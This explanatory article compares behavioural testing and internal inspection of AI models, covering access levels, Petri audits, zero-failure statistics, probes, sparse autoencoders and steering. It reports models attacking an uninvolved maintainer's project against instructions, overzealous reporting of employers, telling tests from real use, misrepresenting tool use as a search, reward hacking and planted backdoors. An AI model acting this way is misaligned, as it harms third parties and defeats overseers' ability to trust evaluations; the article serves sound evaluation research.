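# Testing AI models by their behaviour or by looking inside them, and whether developers' own tests can be trusted

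## The two questions and the kinds of access involved

AI evaluation means gathering evidence about what an AI model can do and what it tends to do, usually before its developer releases it. The strongest models of 2026 come from a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep them on their own servers and sell access. These companies also do most of the testing. When they release a model, they publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks.

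People often confuse two disputes about testing AI models. The first is about which method to use. In behavioural testing, an evaluator gives the model chosen inputs and judges it from its outputs alone. In internal inspection, the evaluator examines the numbers inside the model while it works. The second dispute is about whether the developer should do the evaluating, in a first-party test, or a body outside the company should, in a third-party test. An answer to one doesn't settle the other. For example, someone could believe that inspection is the only reliable method and still be content to let companies do it themselves.

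Companies and researchers disagree on both questions. Commenting in 2021 on the EU's draft AI Act, Google wrote that there "will always be better methods" of verifying a system than access to its source code, and gave auditing inputs and outputs as an example. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls that claim unsubstantiated and argues that serious audits need much more than inputs and outputs. The paper uses "audit" to mean a structured evaluation of whether a model and the methods behind it meet stated criteria. On who should test, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that third-party assessments may help to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", and OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to its own. Many safety researchers outside the companies want external testers to have a larger role.

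### What is inside a model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation arranged in layers. It turns text into numbers, works on the numbers, and turns the result back into text. One unit in the network might take in the numbers 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5, multiply them by 2, −1 and 4, and add up the products to get 1.4. If the total is above zero, the unit passes it to the next layer. Otherwise, it passes zero. The multipliers are called weights, and they stay the same whatever anyone types into the finished model. The total, 1.4, is called an activation, and a different input would produce a different one. Large models have billions of weights or more and compute new activations for every fragment of text they process.

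The weights start out random, and training, rather than a person, sets their values. It repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whatever direction improves the model's output by some measure, such as how well it predicts the next word of a document. The training program finds that direction by computing gradients, which show how much the measure would change if a given weight changed slightly.

An engineer at the company can therefore print out the exact value of every weight and activation and still have no idea what they mean. In an ordinary program, a person wrote the line that checks a password and probably gave the variable a helpful name, but training doesn't name anything. It also doesn't force each concept into one place, so a single unit can help represent many unrelated things, and a concept can be spread across thousands of units. The 1.4 above is precise, but researchers are still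 developing the tools needed to tell whether it has to do with French grammar or with the suspicion that the user is lying.

Casper and colleagues give an example in which both methods address the same worry. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. The behavioural approach is to have some users present themselves as conservative and others as liberal, and to compare the answers. An auditor with access to the internals can instead train a simple classifier on the model's activations and see whether it can tell the two groups of users apart. If it cannot, that is some evidence that the model has not registered the difference and so has nothing to pander to. (It could also mean that the classifier was too simple to find the information.)

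### Four kinds of access

The tests an evaluator can run depend on the access they have. Casper and colleagues take three terms for kinds of access from software testing and add a fourth of their own. With black-box access, an evaluator can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is complete access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and used the model, including training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The source code mentioned in Google's comment falls into this last category, so even if Google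 is entirely right about it, whether auditors should see the weights remains an open question.

They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model's internals, but through an interface that prevents anyone from copying the weights. The table condenses their summary of which techniques each kind of access permits. An "attack" here is an input designed to make the model fail, and an evaluator with gradients can calculate a promising one instead of guessing.

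| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks calculated from gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpreting or altering internal activity | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
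| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewing training data, code and the developer's own tests | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The grey-box column is the least definite. Casper and colleagues filled it in for the common case of an evaluator who sees output probabilities, but an evaluator who sees some of the activations could also do some interpreting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that the first three kinds of access are cumulative, so white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, because an auditor could read all of a company's training documentation without ever sending the model a question.

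A model's written reasoning is harder to classify. Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of that text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, group it with black-box access, which seems right, since the model produces the text and no one has to look inside the network to read it. But outsiders can see it in full only if the developer agrees. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. According to Apollo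 Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), editing the reasoning partway through and letting the model continue from there requires more than standard black-box access. Apollo, which tests models for deception, ran such an experiment with OpenAI.

All these terms describe outsiders' access. A developer already has every kind of access to its own model, although it may not use all of it.

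### Who has done which kind of test

Developers' behavioural tests are the most familiar kind. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reported that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

Outside evaluators also do behavioural testing, and they can vary a test in many ways without looking inside the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, whose maintainer had no connection with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute then recreated the situation in simulation. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work from which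 the model was continuing, adding up to 16 pieces of information that marked the maintainer as real and uninvolved. With about four of these, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it carried on attacking in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

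The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. It could read the models' full written reasoning and ran them without the filters that normally block hacking requests, which is more access than outside testers usually get. This was still behavioural testing, because the researchers changed the input text and read the output. Anthropic published a separate analysis of the same incident.

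Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a developer inspecting its own model. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's researchers searched the model's activations for signs that it took a situation for a test. They used linear probes (simple classifiers trained to read one property from activations) and a tool that turns activations into words. They found such signs at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for remarks to that effect in the model's written reasoning.

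Examples of inspection by an outside evaluator are much harder to find. The newest possible example is in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), which named four organisations whose staff would assess OpenAI's models from within the company. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, will mostly study training records, evaluations and monitoring. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpreting the internals of models and will do that at OpenAI. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

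| | Developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical" | Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 and seven other models would attack uninvolved people |
| Internal inspection | Anthropic looked for signs of test recognition in Mythos Preview's activations | Goodfire is to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

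The bottom right cell is nearly empty for the strongest closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outsiders' grey- and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and at the developer's discretion. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives the usual explanation, which is that companies refuse such access because it could expose trade secrets. When a developer publishes a model's weights, though, anyone with enough computing power can inspect them, and a good deal of academic research on model internals depends on this.

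Some outside work fits neither row. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used non-public information from Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This is outside-the-box evidence, and it is more about the company than any one model. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

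### What hangs on the results

Companies use test results to decide whether to release a model and on what conditions, but the results can mislead them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company had made available for limited internal use. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company then wrote new tests, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator may miss a dangerous capability or overstate one, and that overstating one could lead a company to spend effort on safeguards the model does not need.

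The law has begun to rely on these tests too. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations. These must cover, among other risks, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Apollo Research adds that California's Senate Bill 53 requires comparable assessments, and argues that unreliable tests would also undermine New York's RAISE Act.

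The EU Code also calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that is in practice. It contains three standards, which Charnock and colleagues propose reading as levels of access. They match "best practice" with black-box access and minimal information about the model, "the state of the art" with grey-box access and substantial information, and "more innovative" processes with white-box access and comprehensive information. If regulators adopted that reading, the dispute over method would become partly a matter of legal compliance.

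The public can check almost none of this for itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluators as an answer to that problem. The company wants to be publicly accountable but holds information that it considers too sensitive to publish, so it shows the information to evaluators, who report their conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation. Many safety researchers also told NPR that the programme OpenAI announced in November fell well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators in September.

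## What behavioural testing does and what a clean result shows

Every behavioural test needs inputs for the model and a way to decide which answers are failures. The methods differ mostly in where the inputs come from. When a model passes, the source of the inputs determines how far the result applies to ordinary use.

### Where the inputs come from

The simplest method is a fixed set of questions, which an evaluator writes or collects once and gives to every model. The evaluator then marks the answers against a key or has another model grade them. A set usually holds hundreds to thousands of questions, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025). OpenAI's system cards include results on a set named Challenging Prompts, which consists of real users' prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release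 by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. Fixed sets make it easy to compare models, but they cover only the failures that someone has already thought of or seen. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

In human red-teaming, people play the attacker. If a model refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas, the tester might claim to be a chemistry teacher or split the request into harmless-looking parts, adjusting to each reply. Casper and colleagues count prompts that people write, or help to write, among the most effective attacks on language models. But people tend to write readable sentences, so they are very unlikely to find the attacks that evaluators calculate from gradients, which often look like gibberish. Human testers are also slow, so evaluators now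 get models to do much of the writing. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making a dangerous substance, using a version of Claude that would not refuse to write them.

Evaluators can also exploit the way a model produces text. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment and then picks one partly at random, so it might refuse a prompt 999 times and comply once. Asking thousands of times will probably reveal a rare response that a single attempt would probably miss. Evaluators can also use prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, the first step is", and letting the model continue. This works because a model that has apparently begun to comply often carries on. Or they can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, which removes the failed attempt from the text the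 model reads. These techniques are all behavioural testing, but the developer decides how much of it to allow. Prefilling is off by default in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* because many leading models no longer support it.

### How Petri runs an audit

Petri, which Anthropic released as free, open-source software in October 2025, automates most of a red-teamer's work. A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary English of a situation to test. For example, the model might be doing a routine job inside a company when it comes across evidence of wrongdoing in the files.

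A second model, the auditor, turns the seed into a scenario. It invents the company, writes the standing instructions that the tested model will see, and makes up tools such as an email account. It then plays everyone else in the scenario. If the tested model requests the documents for tomorrow's meeting, the auditor writes them, and if it sends an email, the auditor writes the reply. The conversation is limited to 30 turns by default, and the auditor can rewind it if an approach fails. Finally, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, citing the messages behind each score. The current version scores 38 such qualities. Researchers then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

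Anthropic used this scenario to find out when models report their employers. It varied one factor at a time and found that reporting depended heavily on how much freedom the instructions gave the model and on whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models reported companies for things the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. It would be hard to learn this from a fixed list of questions, because testers only think of the interesting variations after reading the first transcripts.

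Petri's scores are harder to interpret than its transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model on 181 seeds with two different auditors, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. The researchers caution that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour, a proportion they call "largely arbitrary". A low deception score therefore doesn't measure the percentage of users the model will deceive.

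It's also unclear how much of the overall score reflects the serious misbehaviour that Petri was built to find. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, gave 15 models 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had a judge model flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Ordinary chats may reveal more about high-stakes behaviour than one would expect. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious reading, that common faults such as making things up or complying too readily account for much of the Petri score.

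To make the scenarios in *Petri 2.0* more realistic, the researchers hid opportunities for misbehaviour deeper in the conversation, among mundane material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, but the researchers found from the transcripts that some models had missed or ignored the opportunities. A better score on that scale could therefore mean that the model behaved well or that it never noticed the chance to behave badly.

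Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. An add-on to the latest version runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use.

### The arithmetic of zero failures

Suppose that an evaluator runs n tests and the model passes all of them. How often might it still fail?

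If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually calculate the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. To find it, they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

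After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a model would fail 30,000 times in 100 million uses, which is not many uses for a popular model. Jones and colleagues write that deployed models handle billions of queries a day.

Other fields have long faced this problem. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that no patient had during the trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For self-driving cars, the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, which reports the calculation, says the test driving could take hundreds of years.

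The bound is easy to misuse as a forecast. A model that passes 100 tests has a bound of 3%, and one that passes 10,000 has a bound of 0.03%, even if the two are equally safe. A company that chose the model with the lower bound would be choosing the one with more tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not happened yet, warns that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire when they are used in later calculations.

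Forecasting a failure rate from zero failures requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before testing, and no such assumption is neutral. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the expected rate after 10,000 clean tests is about 1 in 10,000, or 10,000 failures in 100 million uses. Another standard assumption, which Williams and colleagues use to smooth their own counts, halves that to 5,000. The statistics paper recommends using whatever real information exists instead. For an AI model, that might include how often its predecessor failed.

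The figures are different for a failure with a rare trigger. If a model misbehaves on only one prompt in a million, the chance that 10,000 random prompts include at least one that triggers the failure is 1 − (0.999999)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. The evaluator would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one, according to a formula in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026). In 100 million uses, the trigger would come up about 100 times, which would matter a lot if the model gave working instructions for a biological weapon each time, though hardly at all if it gave a rude reply.

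Jones and colleagues got more information from each test by measuring how likely a prompt was to work, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether it worked. A prompt that works once in a thousand tries will probably look harmless in ten tries, but it will almost certainly work at least once if users send it 10,000 times. The researchers took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, fitted a curve showing how the worst case grows with the number of prompts, and extended the curve to larger numbers. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

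These forecasts are useful, but they have limits. Measuring small probabilities by repeating prompts takes many queries, so in most experiments the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model, which requires grey-box access. They tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test set, far short of billions of queries. In one set of experiments, the forecast was too low about a third of the time. The researchers also assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source.

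### When the tests do not resemble use

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it will change. Casper and colleagues make the more general point that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without some further assumption.

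Srivastava illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. Its developer tests it on data with very little snow, and someone then buys it in a region where it snows on nearly every trip. The tests accurately measured how the car drives in the developer's conditions, which differ from the buyer's.

Suppose again that the trigger appears in one test prompt in a million, but in one in ten of the prompts people really send. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, when the true rate is 10%, more than 300 times higher. The evaluator could not detect this error from the test results.

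Better statistical methods would not solve this problem. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, any estimate made from m random tests will be off by at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ on average. Here ε is how common the trigger is in the tests, δ is how common it is in use, and L is how much more often the model fails when the trigger is present. With the figures above and a model that always fails on the trigger, this average error is at least 2.5 percentage points. This is because a safe model and an unsafe one would give identical answers in 99% of such test runs, and in those runs the evaluator has to give both the same estimate.

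Choosing the questions more carefully helps if the evaluator has some idea where to look, but not if the triggers are scattered at random. Srivastava shows that in the random case, even an evaluator who uses all the previous answers to choose each question has at most an mε chance of hitting a trigger, which is again 1% in this example. (Such triggers would be just as rare in use, unless someone who knew the secret sent them deliberately.) Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant triggers that no feasible amount of querying will find, and that in some simple kinds of model even full access to the weights won't reveal them.

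These are worst cases, and most models are presumably not built to defeat their evaluators. But fixed question sets, red-teaming and Petri all break the sampling assumption because they deliberately concentrate on difficult situations, so the rule of three can't turn their results into a failure rate for ordinary use. Surviving 10,000 determined attacks may well be more impressive than getting through 10,000 ordinary chats, but it could also be less informative if real attackers think of something the testers didn't. No formula can settle which it is. A model that can tell a test from real use, as GPT-5.2 nearly always could with traditional tests, might also behave differently in the two.

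OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. The company takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes identifying details, and deletes the older model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and graders count the failures. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to check how well the test predicted the new model's failures.

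The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Williams and colleagues also tested whether each method could predict the direction of larger changes, where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Replaying conversations was right in 12 of 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts was right in 7 of 13, barely better than chance. So a set of hard questions can be useful for finding failures but still predict poorly how often users will run into them.

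One forecast badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the software in the simulation and in the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. "The same distribution" therefore has to cover the model's tools and surroundings as well as the prompts.

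OpenAI acknowledges that, in its experiments, the method could not be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so the company still relies on adversarial tests for rare and severe risks. Outside evaluators also don't have the private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat as a substitute and got surprisingly good predictions for ordinary chat. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, than for the other kinds. This is a serious gap because companies now sell these models largely as agents.

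The value of a clean result also depends on whether the evaluator would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, tells them to check how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events. If a grader catches only half of a model's failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, and 10,000 clean tests are consistent with up to 60,000 failures in 100 million uses instead of 30,000. Williams and colleagues note that their graders often need the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and that future models may reason less openly.

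### Whether an audit needs to know why

Casper and colleagues list five limitations of black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, disputes them one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She thinks an audit should establish whether a system is harming people and leave others to work out why.

| Limitation of black-box access | O'Neil's reply |
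|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so evaluators choose them by rules of thumb and miss unusual failures | Auditors can use all the historical data they can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
| Evaluators cannot study components, such as filters, separately | True, but an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is a separate job |
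| Results can mislead, since a system may pass tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning is unimportant if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| Tests give little help with fixing the failures they find | True, but an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest |

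Historical data avoids the sampling problem when it comes from a system's actual use. For example, an algorithm that decides which patients get extra care makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, and each decision is recorded. An auditor can use these records to compare how the algorithm treated black and white patients, without inventing inputs that might not match real cases.

An unreleased model has no such records. OpenAI uses records from earlier models instead, but people may use a more capable model for different things. Records are also a poor defence against rare disasters. Like any clean result, a year without a disaster only puts an upper bound on how often they happen, and the first recorded disaster may be the one the audit was meant to prevent.

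Even when a chatbot's records exist, they are harder to use than a hospital's, because they show what the model wrote but usually not what the user then did with it. OpenAI has AI judges search millions of conversations for misbehaviour, guided by signs that the user's mood was worsening. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models. But users seemed unable to notice some of the misbehaviour the judges found, so an auditor who relied on complaints would have missed it.

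O'Neil is right about components as long as the audited system is the one people will use. A language model is often used in many products with different filters, and a clean result for one product may not hold for another. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 with its filters off could therefore show things that tests of the ordinary product could not. This is a reason to give evaluators more control over the system, but those tests involved no internal inspection.

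The disagreement about misleading results depends on the word "consistently", which O'Neil emphasises. A lending algorithm might have two biases that happen to cancel out among this year's applicants. It would pass every test for discrimination this year, then fail next year when different people apply. An auditor who checks every month would catch the change after some people had been treated unfairly, and the lender could perhaps compensate them. Finding failures after they cause harm is a reasonable way to supervise lending, but it would be a terrible way to learn that a model will help someone build a weapon.

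Casper and colleagues also worry about developers who tune a system to pass known tests. O'Neil's approach makes this harder, though she doesn't mention it. A developer can easily tune a model to a list of 500 questions, but it is much harder to get good results on a complete record of how the model treated everyone unless it actually treated them well.

Neither side defends explanations based only on a model's inputs and outputs. O'Neil can do without them if an auditor only has to judge whether a system causes harm. But Casper and colleagues point out that people in the EU harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation, which a verdict on harm wouldn't satisfy. That leaves open whether looking inside a model would produce better explanations, and O'Neil is sceptical of those too.

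Her division between auditors and engineers makes sense for outside auditors, but not for a company testing its own model, where the people who find a failure usually want to fix it. The obvious fix is to train the model on the prompts it failed, but Casper and colleagues warn that this can leave the underlying problem in place. If the company then reruns the same prompts and the model passes them all, the rule of three no longer applies, because the model has been trained on them.

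## What internal inspection does and how far its readings can be trusted

A company that has trained a model on the prompts it failed could look inside the model to see whether the underlying fault is still there. Its engineers can easily save the activations each layer computes for a fragment of text, but they need tools to interpret them. The simplest tool, the linear probe, can only test for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. One of the newest, the natural language autoencoder, describes the activations in English, though parts of the description are often false.

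### Linear probes

*The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique" and illustrates it with an imaginary model with only three neurons, the units that produce activations. In this example, a researcher has the model process cats in various contexts and averages the activations.

Someone looking for deception can do this with two piles of answers, one deceptive and one honest. Suppose the three activations average 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the deceptive answers, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for the honest ones. Subtracting the second list from the first gives 0.6, 0 and −0.4, which can serve as the probe's weights. (These are separate from the model's own weights, which stay as they were.) The probe multiplies each activation h by its weight w, adds up the products, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold t:

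w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ > t

The deceptive average scores 0.44 and the honest average scores −0.08, so the researcher might put the threshold halfway between them, at 0.18. A new answer with activations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.42 + 0 − 0.08 = 0.34, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it. A real model has thousands of activations, and a training program usually chooses the probe's weights, but the calculation is the same.

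Running a probe also takes very little compute, so a company can run one on every answer its model gives. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

A probe's reliability depends on the two sets of examples used to train it, such as honest and deceptive answers. Researchers rarely have confirmed examples of a model deceiving people on its own initiative, so they may have to instruct a model to lie and use those answers instead. The probe then learns whatever distinguishes the two sets, which could be deception but could also be the presence of an instruction to lie. It might therefore work perfectly in the laboratory but miss a model that lies without being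 told to.

Even a good probe shows only that some information is present in the activations. A model summarising a novel about a con man probably has activations related to deception, even if its summary is honest. In the university lecture *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) distinguishes this "representational" evidence from causal evidence, which researchers get by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

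### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a probe catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers would produce these results:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%, because 1% of the honest answers far outnumbers all the deceptive ones. In general, if r is the proportion of answers that are deceptive, s the share of those the probe catches, and f the share of honest answers it flags, the proportion of alarms that are right is rs / (rs + f(1 − r)).

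In a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be right. That figure would overstate how reliable its alarms are in everyday use, where deceptive answers are rarer.

Catching the last 1% of deceptive answers would hardly help, because still only about 9% of alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about 91%. A company could get about the same improvement by sending each flagged answer to a second, slower check with the same error rates as the probe, if the two made their mistakes independently. They might not, because a short story in which a character lies could easily set off both.

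The answers that pass are more reassuring. Only about 1 in 99,000 of them is deceptive, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all answers. But that figure depends on the 99% catch rate, which researchers can measure only on deception they already know about.

It is also hard to tell from the number of alarms whether a model as a whole is deceptive. A completely honest model would set off about 1,000 alarms in 100,000 answers, only 98 fewer than the deceptive one, so the evaluator would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, an honest model would set off 1,100 alarms, slightly more than the deceptive model in the table.

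### Sparse autoencoders

To use a probe, a researcher must already know what to look for. Labelling the neurons one at a time wouldn't solve this problem, because concepts are mixed together in them, a form of what researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the concepts by converting the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any moment.

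It calculates each feature in almost the same way as a probe calculates its score, by taking a weighted sum of the activations, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

Here h is the list of activations, eᵢ is the list of weights for feature i, and cᵢ is the constant. Each feature is in effect a probe trained without labelled examples. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses the same formula for a related tool in GPT-2, a small, old language model, where roughly 10 to 20 features were active for each fragment of text.

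The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. Each feature has its own pattern dᵢ, and the rebuilt activations ĥ are the sum of the patterns, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, plus a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The researcher sets its size by choosing λ.

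Suppose a model has two neurons with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, and the autoencoder has three features available: A, with the pattern (1, 0), B, with (0, 1), and C, with (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations perfectly with 0.6 of A and 0.8 of B, or with 1.0 of C. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 for the first option and 0.10 for the second, so training favours C. If A relates to France and B to cooking, C might be French cooking. A single combined feature is convenient for the reader, but it means that the features reflect partly the model and partly the penalty.

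The features have no names at first, so a person or another model labels each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, mention a feature in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that corresponds to "ends with 91" and was active while the model worked on a sum whose answer was 491. They also warn that features can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. This is a serious problem for a safety check, because an inspector who finds no feature for deception can't tell whether the model has no such concept or the autoencoder missed it.

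Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results when it tried them on practical tasks. Anthropic's researchers have found more use for them, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, still call them "a valuable tool".

Even a perfect set of features would not make the model readable like an ordinary program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a model has to squeeze the connections between its features through a limited number of channels. As a result, two features that never occur together can have a strong connection that does nothing useful, or even makes the model slightly worse. Someone tracing the connections would find what looks like a mechanism but plays no part in what the model does.

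### Steering

Steering provides the causal evidence that a probe lacks. The researcher adds a chosen list of numbers v to the activations while the model is running, multiplied by a strength α:

h → h + αv

A common way to get v is to record the activations in two situations and subtract one set from the other. In the imaginary model, the activations for deceptive and honest answers differed by 0.6, 0 and −0.4. Subtracting v from the flagged answer's activations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the model then answers honestly, here and on many other questions, v is probably involved in its deception. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the model wasn't using.

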